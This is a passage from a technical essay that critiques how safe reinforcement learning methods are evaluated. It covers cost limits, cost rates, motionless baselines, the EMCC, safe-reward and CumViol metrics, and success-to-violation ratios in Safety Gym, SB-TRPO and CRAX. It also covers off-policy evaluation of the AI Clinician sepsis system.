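| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO keeps more than three-quarters of PPO's return, but it exceeds the cost limit on nearly all tasks and so ranks below both Lagrangian methods. This ranking surprised Ray and colleagues because earlier work had found the opposite. Neither Lagrangian method has exactly zero violation, but Ray and colleagues count violations within noise of zero as meeting the constraint, which makes their rule less strict. TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian the lower cost rate, so neither dominates.

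The normalised cost rate does not show whether the average training episode met the limit. With 1,000 steps per episode, a limit of 25 corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025. If PPO's cost rate on a task is 0.1, a normalised rate of 0.245 is an actual cost rate of 0.0245, just inside the limit. If PPO's rate is 0.2, the same normalised rate is an actual rate of 0.049, nearly twice the limit.

### A robot that does not move

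The five algorithms do not include a random or motionless baseline, so the table shows how far the safe agents fall short of the naive baseline but not how much better they do than a robot that has learned nothing. A return of 0.24 means 24% of PPO's, which could be a modest success or close to failure depending on what a robot would earn without learning.

For the motionless robot, the reward formula gives the answer. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, a documentation page for a later version of the suite, defines the main part of the reward at step t as

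$$r_t=(D_{t-1}-D_t)\,\beta,$$

where D is the distance to the goal and β is a constant. The robot also earns a bonus each time it arrives. A robot that stays still earns 0. Moving back and forth also adds up to 0, because every approach that earns reward is followed by a retreat that loses it, so the trick from "boat race" does not work here. The rewards for Button and Push likewise depend on getting closer to something.

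The return of a robot acting at random is harder to predict. Ray and colleagues designed Doggo to stay upright and move around under random actions, which could take it into goals as well as hazards. On the normalised scale, an agent that scored 0.24 would have learned a good deal if a random robot scored 0.05, but most of its score would need no learning if a random robot scored 0.2.

A motionless robot's cost should be zero in Goal and Push, because the dangers do not move and Safety Gym's source code keeps an area around the robot clear when it places the objects. In Button, a moving gremlin might run into the robot, so someone would have to measure the cost.

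A motionless robot with no cost would rank above every agent that exceeds the limit, including PPO, TRPO and usually CPO. It would be level with a Lagrangian agent that earns a positive return, because that agent has a better return but a worse cost rate. It might rank above PPO-Lagrangian on the six Doggo tasks, where PPO-Lagrangian had an average normalised return of 0.0 and a cost rate of 0.218. To the precision of the published figures, standing still earns as much reward there and, gremlins aside, causes less harm. PPO-Lagrangian's overall return of 0.24 is the average of 0.348 with Point, 0.373 with Car and 0.0 with Doggo.

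Unconstrained PPO and TRPO both learned to make Doggo walk, so the robot is not too hard to control. Ray and colleagues conclude that the constrained methods struggle to learn walking and safety together. A motionless baseline would have quantified this difficulty by showing that one of the constrained methods did no better than standing still.

A later experiment makes the omission more striking. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) trained five constrained agents on the easier Goal task with the Point robot, also with a cost limit of 25. SAC-Lag, SAC-LB and WCSAC are constrained versions of SAC, which learns from stored past experience. The last column gives the mean cost of the worst half of the episodes.

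| Agent | Return | Mean episode cost | Mean cost, worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −1.57 | 27.07 | 49.00 |
| CPO | −0.36 | 42.60 | 85.20 |
| WCSAC | −5.09 | 42.03 | 73.13 |
| SAC-Lag | 25.73 | 57.07 | 83.00 |
| SAC-LB | 26.41 | 64.60 | 96.93 |

All five exceed the limit, and three have negative returns, which is worse than the return of 0 that a motionless robot would get. Under Ray and colleagues' rule, that robot would rank first, since its cost would also be 0. Ray and colleagues' Lagrangian agents met the limit with worthwhile returns on several Point tasks, so these results do not show that the task is impossible. Eckel and colleagues also used different settings, and their final figures come from only ten episodes for each of three training runs.

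### What a mean cost of 25 can contain

Because the limit applies to an average, an agent can pass with a few very bad episodes. If it has a cost of 0 in 95 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 500 in the other five, its mean cost is 5 × 500/100 = 25, exactly at the limit, although the robot spends half of each bad episode doing something unsafe. If it behaved this way throughout training, its cost rate would be 0.025, the same as that of an agent with a cost of 25 in every episode, so the cost rate would not reveal the bad episodes either. Two of the stricter constraints that Ray and colleagues mention would reject only the uneven agent: a rule that at most 1% of episodes may exceed a cost of 25, and a limit of 100 on the mean cost of the worst 5% of episodes.

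An agent's mean cost may not describe a typical episode. In the table, the worst half of CPO's episodes on the Goal task has a mean cost of 85.2, twice the overall mean of 42.6, which leaves a mean of 0 for the better half. About half its episodes were free of violations, and the others were far over the limit. On a different task, a hopping robot with a speed limit, TRPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 15.1 and a worst-half mean of 15.2, so nearly all its episodes had costs close to the mean.

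### The case for cost rate

The final mean cost also leaves out what happened earlier in training, so Ray and colleagues add the cost rate. They acknowledge that this choice may be controversial, but argue mainly that a lower rate means fewer unsafe events for the same amount of experience. A total would give the same information for runs of equal length, but only a rate allows a sensible comparison between runs of different lengths.

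They also prefer to count all costs, not just those above the limit. If equal costs represent equal harm, a contact in an episode with a cost of 20 matters as much as one in an episode with a cost of 40. The rate is also easy to compare with the limit. If T_ep is the average episode length, the average cost of a training episode is ρ_c T_ep, which meets the limit when ρ_c T_ep ≤ d. An agent can exceed the limit on average during training and still meet it with its final policy, as most methods did with the humanoid robot in CRAX.

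Ray and colleagues concede that a much longer run can obscure harm done early in training by averaging it over more steps. Suppose a robot has 100,000 unsafe contacts in its first million steps and none afterwards. Its cost rate is 0.1 after one million steps, four times the value that corresponds to the limit. After ten million steps the rate is 0.01, well below that value, with the same number of contacts. On a physical robot, each of those contacts can cause harm, so evaluations should report the total alongside the rate.

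They also concede that the cost rate ignores oscillation. A policy that alternates between a mean cost of 0 and a mean cost of 50 during training has the same cost rate as one that stays at 25. The unstable policy is less desirable, especially because its final safety depends on when training stops. A plot of episode cost over time would show the difference.

Some methods may also be unable to achieve a low rate. Ray and colleagues point out that algorithms with no stored experience and no model of the environment have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

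### Consecutive unsafe steps

Eckel and colleagues also object that neither mean cost nor cost rate distinguishes a robot that stays in a forbidden area for a long time from one that briefly crosses its edge many times. They consider the long stay more harmful, and less useful for learning because it gives the agent little information about where the boundary lies.

Their alternative is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. For each episode τ, find the longest unbroken chain of unsafe steps, d_τ^max, and divide it by the episode's length, l_τ. Then take the highest value in each rollout D, the batch of episodes that the algorithm collects before it updates its policy, and average over the rollouts in a given part of training:

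$$\mathrm{MCC}_D=\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau},\qquad \mathrm{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}_{D\sim\pi}\left[\mathrm{MCC}_D\right].$$

In a 50-step episode, a chain of 8 unsafe steps gives 0.16 and a chain of 3 gives 0.06, even if the episodes contain the same total number of unsafe steps. Eckel and colleagues calculate EMCC separately for each third of training, so that safe episodes late in training don't lower the average for dangerous early ones. They can also restrict the average to the worst rollouts. Splitting training into thirds only partly prevents this averaging problem, because if training runs three times as long, the first third covers the whole of the original run.

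To test EMCC, Eckel and colleagues built Circle2D, a task in which an agent tries to approach the centre of a circular forbidden area without entering it. Episodes last at most 50 steps and have a cost limit of 5. On the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate, 0.11. CPO's EMCC fell from 0.47 in the first third of training to 0.31 and then 0.20, while WCSAC's stayed between 0.50 and 0.57. They conclude that CPO explored more safely, a difference the cost rate did not show.

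This result is more convincing because CPO collected ten episodes per rollout and WCSAC only one. The highest of ten values tends to exceed a single value, so the definition of EMCC favours WCSAC, yet CPO still had the lower EMCC. However, CPO's shorter violations during learning did not lead to a safer policy. By the end of training, its mean cost was 8.28, above the limit, while WCSAC's was 0.01.

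EMCC can also be low because an agent has settled on an unsafe policy. On the same level, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to move straight through the forbidden area to the centre. Its final policy had a cost of 9 per episode, nearly twice the limit. If those 9 steps form one chain in a 50-step episode, EMCC is 0.18, close to the agent's 0.19 in the last two thirds of training. The agent's EMCC was the lowest of the five in both periods. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the curve of episode costs. A low, steady EMCC alongside a steady cost above the limit indicates that the agent has stopped exploring and is unsafe.

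The measure also assumes that harm grows with the length of a violation. An agent that alternates between safe and unsafe steps throughout a 50-step episode has 25 unsafe steps, but its longest chain is 1, which gives 0.02. This might be reasonable for a cleaning robot that keeps brushing the edge of a carpet, but not for collisions with people, where a single step can do all the damage.

On a Safety-Gymnasium task in which the Point robot circles between boundaries, SAC-Lag had the lowest EMCC of the five agents in the last two thirds of training. But a third of all its training steps were unsafe, the highest share of the five, and its final policy had a mean cost of 182.4 against a limit of 25.

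## Reward and safety in one table: SB-TRPO and CRAX

Return, mean cost, cost rate and EMCC can each rank a different agent first, so a study that compares many agents needs a rule for judging reward and safety together. Two recent studies of simulated robots use very different rules.

### Safe reward with a cost limit of zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object to positive cost limits. A limit of 25 makes sense if cost stands for wear or battery use, but not if every unit of cost is a catastrophe. They therefore look for the best policy among those that never incur cost. They consider only the finished policy and assume that training happens where violations do no harm.

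Their algorithm, SB-TRPO, changes the policy in small steps, as CPO does. With a cost limit of zero, CPO uses the whole step to reduce cost whenever it can't reach a zero-cost policy in that step, and it often learns a cautious policy that earns little reward. SB-TRPO requires each step to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest available cost reduction, and within that requirement it chooses the step to raise reward. Wagner and colleagues set this fraction, the safety bias, at 0.75 for every task.

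They compared SB-TRPO with ten constrained algorithms on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Every algorithm had five training runs of 20 million steps, and the ten baselines had a cost limit of zero. The scores come from the most recent 50 training episodes. If episode i has return R_i and cost C_i, the two joint measures over N episodes are

$$\text{safety probability}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[C_i=0],\qquad \text{safe reward}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i\,\mathbf 1[C_i=0].$$

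The indicator **1**[C_i = 0] is 1 if episode i has no violations and 0 otherwise. Safety probability is therefore a survival rate in which any violation counts as the disaster.

Wagner and colleagues print negative safe rewards in red and safety probabilities below 50% in italics. They grey out Pareto-dominated pairs, where another method does at least as well on both measures and better on one. They bold the best safe reward among methods with a safety probability of at least 50%, and the best safety probability among methods with a positive safe reward.

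These are the results of eight of the eleven methods on Point Goal, at the level with the most hazards:

| Method | Return | Mean cost | Safe reward | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 0.95 | 15% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 2.2 | 34% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 1.3 | 47% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 1.6 | 68% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 0.09 | 79% |
| RCPO | 0.0 | 12 | −0.01 | 85% |
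| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 86% |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | −2.2 | 88% |

CUP has the highest return, FOCOPS the highest safe reward, and C-TRPO the highest safety probability. Under the two conditions, SB-TRPO has the highest safe reward and TRPO-Lagrangian the highest safety probability.

### What the 50% bar does

Wagner and colleagues conclude that SB-TRPO consistently has either the best safe reward or the best safety probability. On the two Goal tasks, this depends on the bar. Without it, FOCOPS would have the best safe reward on Point Goal, and also on Car Goal, where it scored 1.6 with a safety probability of 27% and SB-TRPO scored 1.4 with 66%. SB-TRPO doesn't have the best safety probability on either task, so it would come first on neither measure. (The Car Goal difference is small beside the spread between training runs, since FOCOPS has a standard deviation of 2.3.)

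The exact height of the bar matters less. On Point Goal, SB-TRPO ranks first with any bar from 35% to 68%. A bar of 70% would exclude SB-TRPO and put TRPO-Lagrangian first, with a safe reward of 0.09.

Some safety bar is reasonable in a study that treats every violation as a catastrophe, because FOCOPS has violations in about two thirds of episodes. But SB-TRPO has them in about one third, so it is also far from the stated goal. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that no method comes close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and they recommend additional safeguards in deployment.

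A second version of SB-TRPO estimates the value of actions with an extra trained network, called a critic. With the same safety bias, it reached a safe reward of 5.0 on Point Goal with a safety probability of 51%, and 5.9 on Car Goal with 40%. In the main table, it would come first on Point Goal by a wide margin. The 50% bar would exclude it on Car Goal, although its safe reward there is four times that of the version in the table. On Point Goal, the standard deviation of its safety probability between runs was 9 percentage points, so another five runs could easily have put it below the bar there too.

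Requiring safe reward to be positive excludes a robot that stands still, which earns exactly 0. However, noise can determine whether a method meets this requirement. On Point Goal, TRPO-Lagrangian qualifies with 0.09 and RCPO fails with −0.01, but this difference is smaller than their standard deviations of about 0.3 and 0.4.

Safe reward has a further problem when returns are negative, because a violation then replaces the negative return with zero and raises the score. On a task with a swimming robot and a speed limit, CPO was safe in 99% of episodes but tended to move backwards, and its safe reward was −3.8. TRPO-Lagrangian, trained with a cost limit of 15, had a violation in every episode, so it scored higher, with a safe reward of 0. Six of the eleven methods have a negative safe reward on Point Goal, so a motionless robot would have outranked them. Wagner and colleagues included neither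 a motionless robot nor an unconstrained agent.

### The baselines at a second limit

SB-TRPO has no cost limit to set, but the baselines do, and a limit of zero suits some of them badly. Wagner and colleagues explain that the penalty in a Lagrangian method can then only grow, since the cost is never below the limit. They retrained four baselines with a limit of 15. On Point Goal, the results were:

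| Method | Safe reward, limit 0 | Safety probability, limit 0 | Safe reward, limit 15 | Safety probability, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.09 | 79% | −0.18 | 82% |
| CPO | −1.3 | 86% | 0.29 | 69% |
| RCPO | −0.01 | 85% | 1.0 | 71% |
| C-TRPO | −2.2 | 88% | 1.2 | 66% |

At the higher limit, C-TRPO is about as safe as SB-TRPO (66% against 68%), and the gap in safe reward shrinks from 3.8 to 0.4. With five runs each and standard deviations of 0.5, a gap of 0.4 doesn't clearly show that one is better. On Point Push, RCPO and C-TRPO with a limit of 15 both meet the 50% threshold and have higher safe rewards than SB-TRPO, but they are about 20 percentage points less safe.

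Wagner and colleagues instead conclude from these results that a positive limit makes the baselines less safe without much gain in reward. The swimming robot results support this conclusion. All four baselines fell to a safety probability of 1% or less, while SB-TRPO reached 98%. The baselines presumably scored so low because they used some of the permitted cost in nearly every episode. SB-TRPO's advantage is therefore large on some tasks, but on Point Goal much of it comes from the limit chosen for the baselines.

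### Wins and the share of tasks passed

The second study, *CRAX*, returns to a cost limit of 25 and counts an agent as safe if its mean episode cost is below that. The benchmark has eight tasks. Three are navigation tasks like those of Safety Gym, four require a robot to move forward under some restriction, and one uses a robot arm. Each task has three levels of difficulty. In Spider Lift, for example, a six-legged robot must walk while keeping two, three or four of its feet off the floor.

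The simulation runs entirely on a graphics processor, which makes much larger experiments practical. Its designers trained eight methods for 500 million steps, with ten training runs for each combination of method, task and level. According to the main text, the final scores are averages over 128 test episodes, but according to the appendix they come from episodes collected during training.

The comparison includes two simple baselines. PPO, the naive baseline, ignores cost. PPOCost subtracts each unit of cost from the reward, without setting a limit or adjusting the penalty. The other six methods handle the constraint in different ways.

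A method wins a task if it has the highest reward among the methods that are safe on it. Unlike Safety Gym's ranking rule, this one does not use the cost rate during training. The first two numeric columns below give the published totals over the 24 combinations of task and level. The last two give a recount from the published results for each task, with the pass mark raised from 25 to 25.5.

| Method | Wins | Tasks safe | Wins, mark at 25.5 | Tasks safe, mark at 25.5 |
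|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2 | 12% | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| PPOLag | 2 | 96% | 1 | 100% |
| PPOPID | 1 | 79% | 1 | 88% |
| PPOSauté | 1 | 25% | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 8 | 75% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 5 | 92% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 5 | 75% |

P3O has the most wins but exceeds the cost limit on nearly three tasks in ten. PPOLag is safe on almost every task but seldom has the best return. The designers call P3O and FOCOPS the strongest baselines and mention PPOLag's safety separately.

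Raising the cost limit by 2% ties CRPO with FOCOPS on wins and with P3O on safety. Such small differences matter because several methods aim for a mean cost of exactly 25, and even a method that does so perfectly will come out slightly above the limit about half the time. On the easiest level of Point Goal, FOCOPS earned a reward of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1 and lost to PPOLag, which earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9.

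Differences in cost below the limit don't affect which method wins. On the middle level of Humanoid Velocity, P3O won with a reward of 1,786 and a cost of 18.1, while PPOCost earned a reward of 1,542 at a cost of 0.4. If each unit of cost were a fall or a collision, people would probably give up 14% of the reward to avoid nearly all of them.

The rule also gives credit for safety on tasks where it was automatic or useless. PPO was safe on only three of the 24 combinations, and every other method was safe on those three too. They add 12.5 percentage points to each method's safety share without testing its safety mechanism, and they include both of PPO's wins. Safety was useless on the hardest level of Spider Lift, which P3O won with a reward of 0.1. Four other constrained methods earned 0.0 and also count as safe, while PPO earned 15.6 at a cost of 135.9. None of the five safe methods learned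 the task, but a minimum reward like the one in SB-TRPO's table would have to be well above zero to exclude them all.

PPOCost is a useful check on the more elaborate methods. On the hardest level of Walker Pathway, it earned a reward of 4,303 at a cost of 8.9, about twice the reward of any other safe method. But its cost was above 150 on all three levels of Point Push. The same penalty works on one task and fails on another, which is why Ray and colleagues object to fixed penalties.

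The published table lists wins and safety in separate columns, although its caption describes the total as a "sum of wins and average safety percentage". Adding them would make little sense because the safety percentage runs to 100 and the number of wins only to 24, so safety would almost entirely determine the total. PPOLag would get 2 + 96 = 98 and P3O 8 + 71 = 79. Rescaling both to the same range would not solve the problem, because someone would still have to decide how many failed tasks one win is worth.

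### The two pass marks compared

An agent can meet the safety criterion in one study and do poorly in the other. On Point Goal, SB-TRPO had a mean cost of 18, which would count as safe under a limit of 25, but 32% of its episodes had a violation, with an average cost of about 18/0.32 = 56. On Car Circle, PPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 22 and no violations in 86% of episodes, so the remaining 14% had an average cost of about 157.

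Safety probability reflects this concentration but not severity, since an episode with a cost of 1 counts the same as one with a cost of 157. It suits problems where the first violation does all the harm, while mean cost suits those where harm adds up. From both figures, a reader can work out the average cost of a bad episode, as above.

### Harm and luck in training

The designers of *CRAX* also measured how far four of the methods exceeded the limit on the way to their final scores. If Ĉ(t) is the mean episode cost after t training steps, training runs from T₀ to T₁, and d is the limit, cumulative violation is

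$$\mathrm{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\bigl(\hat C(t)-d,\,0\bigr)\,dt.$$

A value of 0.5 means that the cost during training exceeded the limit by 50% on average. On the easiest level, P3O, the method with the most wins, had the highest value of the four methods on every task except Point Circle. On Humanoid Velocity, its average excess was larger than the limit itself. P3O also learned fastest on average.

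Unlike the cost rate, cumulative violation leaves out costs below the limit, so an agent with a mean cost of 24 throughout training has a cumulative violation of 0. This metric is better for checking whether a method stayed within its limit during training than for measuring total harm.

To find out how many training runs a comparison needs, the designers trained every method 20 times on the easiest level of each task and computed the 95% confidence interval of the mean final score for different numbers of runs. The interval's half-width averaged about 90% of the mean with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. The designers describe the gains beyond five runs as small and used ten for their main results. With ten, the half-width was about 5% of the mean on Point Goal and Point Circle and 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway.

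Whether five runs are enough depends on the size of the difference. A half-width of 22% can support a claim that one method earns three times as much reward as another, but not a claim of a 10% advantage. Adding runs beyond five still narrows the interval, but slowly. If the spread between runs stays the same, halving the interval takes four times as many runs.

Three runs can also give false confidence. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to agree. An experimenter who stopped at three could not have told this from the results.

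More runs don't remove the effect of the settings, however. FOCOPS won Point Push on the easiest level with a reward of 64.3, against 26.6 for PPOLag. In a separate experiment with three runs and 300 million steps, the designers lowered PPO's clip setting, which limits how much each update changes the policy. PPOLag's reward rose from 25.3 to 81.2, with a cost of 24.9. A better choice of this setting, which has nothing to do with safety, would have put PPOLag ahead of FOCOPS.

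### Comparing methods at equal safety

An experimenter can compare methods that differ in both reward and safety by adjusting them until they are equally safe, then comparing only their rewards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this. A dead end is a state from which no policy can avoid failure, such as when a car is too close to a wall to brake in time. The paper's method, DEA-RRL, estimates the risk of each proposed action, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy takes over.

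The older Recovery RL (2021) also hands control to a recovery policy, but it estimates risk as if the agent would continue with its ordinary policy. That policy may be poor at avoiding danger, so Recovery RL intervenes more often. Zhang and colleagues gave the methods different thresholds so that they would reach similar safety, then tested the trained policies in 500 episodes, ending an episode when a violation occurred.

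| Task and method | Return | Episodes with a violation | Violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal: Recovery RL | 1.2 | 7.8% | 408 |
| Point Goal: DEA-RRL | 14.1 | 3.5% | 236 |
| Car Goal: Recovery RL | 1.8 | 4.3% | 1,006 |
| Car Goal: DEA-RRL | 15.4 | 9.1% | 786 |
| Car Goal: WCSAC | 18.7 | 3.5% | 6,199 |

The match is loose, but this doesn't affect the conclusion on Point Goal, where DEA-RRL is better on both measures. On Car Goal, DEA-RRL's violation rate is more than twice Recovery RL's, so some of its higher return may come from taking more risk. The gap in return, 1.8 versus 15.4, is probably too large for risk alone to explain, but a closer match would have settled the question.

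The Car Goal results also show that comparing methods at the same level of final safety doesn't account for harm during training. WCSAC has the best return and the lowest final violation rate of the three methods, but it had about eight times as many violations as DEA-RRL during training. DEA-RRL and Recovery RL had already learned about danger from stored data, and the training count excludes the many failures in that data.

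A stricter comparison would set a target violation rate, such as 5% of episodes, tune every method to it, and then measure return in new training runs. The actual violation rates should appear next to the returns, because the tuning will never be exact. The result would hold only for that target, and some methods may be unable to reach it.

### Plotting return against cost

Training each method at several cost limits shows whether a ranking holds at more than one of them. Each limit gives one point on a plot of return against cost. A method's reward–cost frontier consists of the points that none of its other settings dominate. If one method's frontier lies above another's everywhere, that method is better at any cost level. If the frontiers cross, the better method depends on how much cost is acceptable.

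These studies contain only parts of such a plot. Wagner and colleagues varied SB-TRPO's safety bias from 0.6 to 0.9 and found a nearly straight line between reward and safety probability, with the baselines typically below it. But they report a second limit for only four baselines on four tasks. In *CRAX*, only PPOLag has results at limits of 15, 25 and 35. Its cost followed the limit on every task, and tightening the limit by 10 reduced the reward much more than loosening it by 10 increased it. Zhang and colleagues varied the threshold for DEA-RRL and Recovery RL on Point Goal. At equal thresholds, the two were similarly safe, but DEA-RRL had a far higher return. This comparison supports DEA-RRL better than the loosely matched table does.

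If an agent chooses at random between two trained policies before each episode, its average reward and safety probability lie on the straight line between theirs. Any two policies therefore give a straight frontier without further training. Training at intermediate settings improves on this only if the frontier bulges above the line, as PPOLag's does.

### Ratios of success to violations

Recovery RL's evaluation divided successes by violations, which seems to reduce the whole comparison to one number. This ratio works tolerably when violations are common. With 1,000 successes and an expected 200 violations, the violation count typically varies by chance by about 14 in either direction, so the ratio stays between about 4.7 and 5.4.

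The ratio of successes to violations is unreliable for agents that rarely commit violations, which are the agents safety research is trying to produce. If an agent has 1,000 successes per training run and averages two independent violations, about 14% of runs will have no violations, 27% will have one, 27% two and 18% three. The ratio in those runs will be undefined, 1,000, 500 and 333 respectively, although the agent's behaviour is the same in every run. Adding 1 to the denominator avoids division by zero, but the first violation still halves the score.

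Averaging across runs makes this worse, because a run that happens to have few violations dominates the mean. Three runs with 1,000 successes each and 1, 10 and 10 violations have ratios of 1,000, 100 and 100, with a mean of 400. Dividing total successes by total violations gives 143. The inverse ratio, violations per success, is steadier when violations are rare because it approaches zero, but it becomes unstable when successes are rare.

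*Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* uses a related measure, the reward per training step divided by the total number of violations. On a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, a method called SMBPO scores highest at 28.7, ahead of the study's own method at 23.5. Yet the paper reports that SMBPO failed to learn a good policy on that task. A method with a poor reward can still score well if it has few violations, so the ratio does not show whether a high score comes from high reward or few violations.

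This measure also depends on the length of training. If an agent behaves the same way for twice as many steps, its reward per step stays the same and its violations double, so its score halves. The study's plots of episode reward against cumulative violations avoid this division and show that SMBPO's reward on Ant remained low.

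## Medical treatment policies: random, no-treatment and fixed-rule baselines

Researchers can easily run a new baseline on simulated robots, but rarely in medicine, because they may not give seriously ill patients random doses or no treatment just to compare the results with a learned policy. Instead, they use records of patients whom doctors treated as they saw fit to estimate how each policy would have performed. In one well-known case, this method made giving no drugs look better than the doctors' treatment.

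Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Intensive-care doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous (IV) fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that constrict the blood vessels, but there is little agreement about how much of each to give and when. In October 2018, *Nature Medicine* published a paper on the AI Clinician, an RL system that recommends doses of both. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticised the paper in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, and the system's developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), defended it in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

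The developers grouped patients' measurements into 750 states. Every four hours, the system picks one of 25 actions, which combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. The developers used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, to count how often each action led from one state to another. They then computed the best policy for a simulated patient whose state changes with these frequencies. The reward is 100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The system can choose only actions that doctors had taken fairly often in the same state.

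### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a policy would do from data gathered while another policy acted. In this case the other policy is the doctors' own practice. The AI Clinician's developers used weighted importance sampling (WIS), which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the tested policy would have chosen. If patient i had T_i treatment decisions and a return of G_i, the weight w_i and the estimated value of policy π are

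$$w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T_i}\frac{\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}{\pi_D(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)},\qquad \hat V^{\pi}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the tested policy takes action a in state s, and π_D(a|s) is the same probability for the doctors.

Suppose doctors gave a drug to 80 of 100 patients in the same recorded state, and each patient needed only one decision. A policy of never giving the drug matches how the other 20 were treated. Each of those 20 gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so together they represent all 100. This works if the 20 resemble the 80 in everything else that affects survival. If the doctors withheld the drug because those patients looked healthier in some way the state does not record, the policy gets credit for their good health.

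*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) appeared five months before the AI Clinician and uses a very similar sepsis problem as its running example. It mentions a related assumption. Treating fluids and vasopressors as the only actions implies that doctors control nothing else, although patients may receive other treatments too. If patients who get less fluid also tend to get antibiotics sooner, for example, the estimated effect of the fluid policy will include the effect of the antibiotics.

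### Why giving no drugs scored so well

The developers built the model and computed a policy 500 times, then plotted the estimated values of these policies next to those of the doctors' policy, a random policy and a zero-drug policy. The best learned policy had a much higher estimated value than the doctors' policy. But Jeter and colleagues noticed that the zero-drug policy also scored higher than the doctors' in most runs, and asked how not treating patients with sepsis could be better on average.

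The do-nothing baseline, which usually shows how easy a task is, exposed a fault in the measurement method here. Komorowski and colleagues accept that the zero-drug estimate is misleading. A zero-drug policy has probability 0 of giving any drug, so a single dose reduces a patient's weight to 0. The estimate therefore uses only patients who never received a drug, who are the healthiest.

The weights should correct for this by giving a very large weight to any severely ill patient who went untreated, but the data may contain no such patient. In an invented example, 1,000 patients have 14 decisions each, close to the average of 14.42 in the AI Clinician's data. For the 600 who are mildly ill, doctors withhold drugs with a probability of 95% at each decision, and 10% die. For the 400 who are severely ill, the probability is only 10%, and 40% die. Overall, 78% of patients survive and 22% die,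 so the doctors' policy has a value of 78 − 22 = 56.

About 293 of the mildly ill patients never receive a drug (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49), and each gets a weight of about 2. The chance that a severely ill patient goes untreated throughout is 0.1¹⁴, or one in 100 trillion, so the records contain none. The zero-drug estimate is then 90 − 10 = 80, above the doctors' 56. The estimate would still be 80 if every severely ill patient would have died without drugs, even though 460 of the 1,000 patients would then die under the zero-drug policy and its true value would be 8.

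A common check on such estimates is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which falls when a few patients have most of the weight. In this example the weights are equal, so it is 293, which looks adequate. Comparing the severity of the weighted patients with that of the whole group would reveal the problem.

Jeter and colleagues show that the kind of evidence that favours the AI Clinician can also favour a no-treatment policy. They do not show that the evidence for no treatment is equally strong, or claim that the random policy also beat the doctors.

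### Whether the fault extends to the learned policy

Jeter and colleagues argue that the learned policy benefits from the same bias. When a patient dies despite good care, the death counts fully against the doctors but hardly counts against the AI Clinician if it would have chosen different doses, because the patient then has almost no weight. They suggest that the system can therefore score better by disagreeing with the doctors on difficult patients.

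Komorowski and colleagues reply that the learned policy is nothing like the zero-drug policy. On average, it recommends more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors gave. They argue that a system biased towards healthy untreated patients would mostly recommend no drugs. They also point out that patients drop out of the estimate when the doctor and the system disagree, regardless of which was wrong.

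This reply answers the charge that the system learned to withhold treatment. It doesn't settle whether the system's estimated value is too high, because that depends on which patients received the recommended doses, whatever those doses were. Long sequences of decisions make a match unlikely. If doctors agreed with the system half the time at every decision, only about one patient in 16,000 would match on all 14 decisions, and the MIMIC-III test set had 3,417 patients. Matches are more common among short stays and among stable patients whom nearly all doctors treat alike. Evaluators often give the tested policy some probability of choosing other doses, so that a mismatch reduces a patient's weight in the estimate instead of removing the patient, but the closest matches still dominate.

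In 513 of the 750 states, doctors took the recommended action more than 5% of the time. Komorowski and colleagues cite this as evidence that the system recommends familiar treatments, which is useful for safety because the system won't suggest a dose that nobody has tried. But if doctors agree with the policy only 5% of the time at each step, hardly any patients will have received the recommended treatment throughout.

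The developers also tested the simulated patient population by generating 2.5 million courses of treatment that followed the doctors' policy. Of these, 22.47% ended in death, compared with 22.5% of the real patients. The model therefore reproduces the death rate under the treatment that doctors gave. The test does not cover outcomes under other treatment, which the AI Clinician's advantage depends on.

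Picking the best of 500 policies adds another upward bias if the same estimates are used to pick the policy and to measure its value. If all 500 were equally good and each estimate had random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest estimate would be about 15 points too high. Evaluating the chosen policy on fresh data removes this bias, but not the error from unrepresentative matches.

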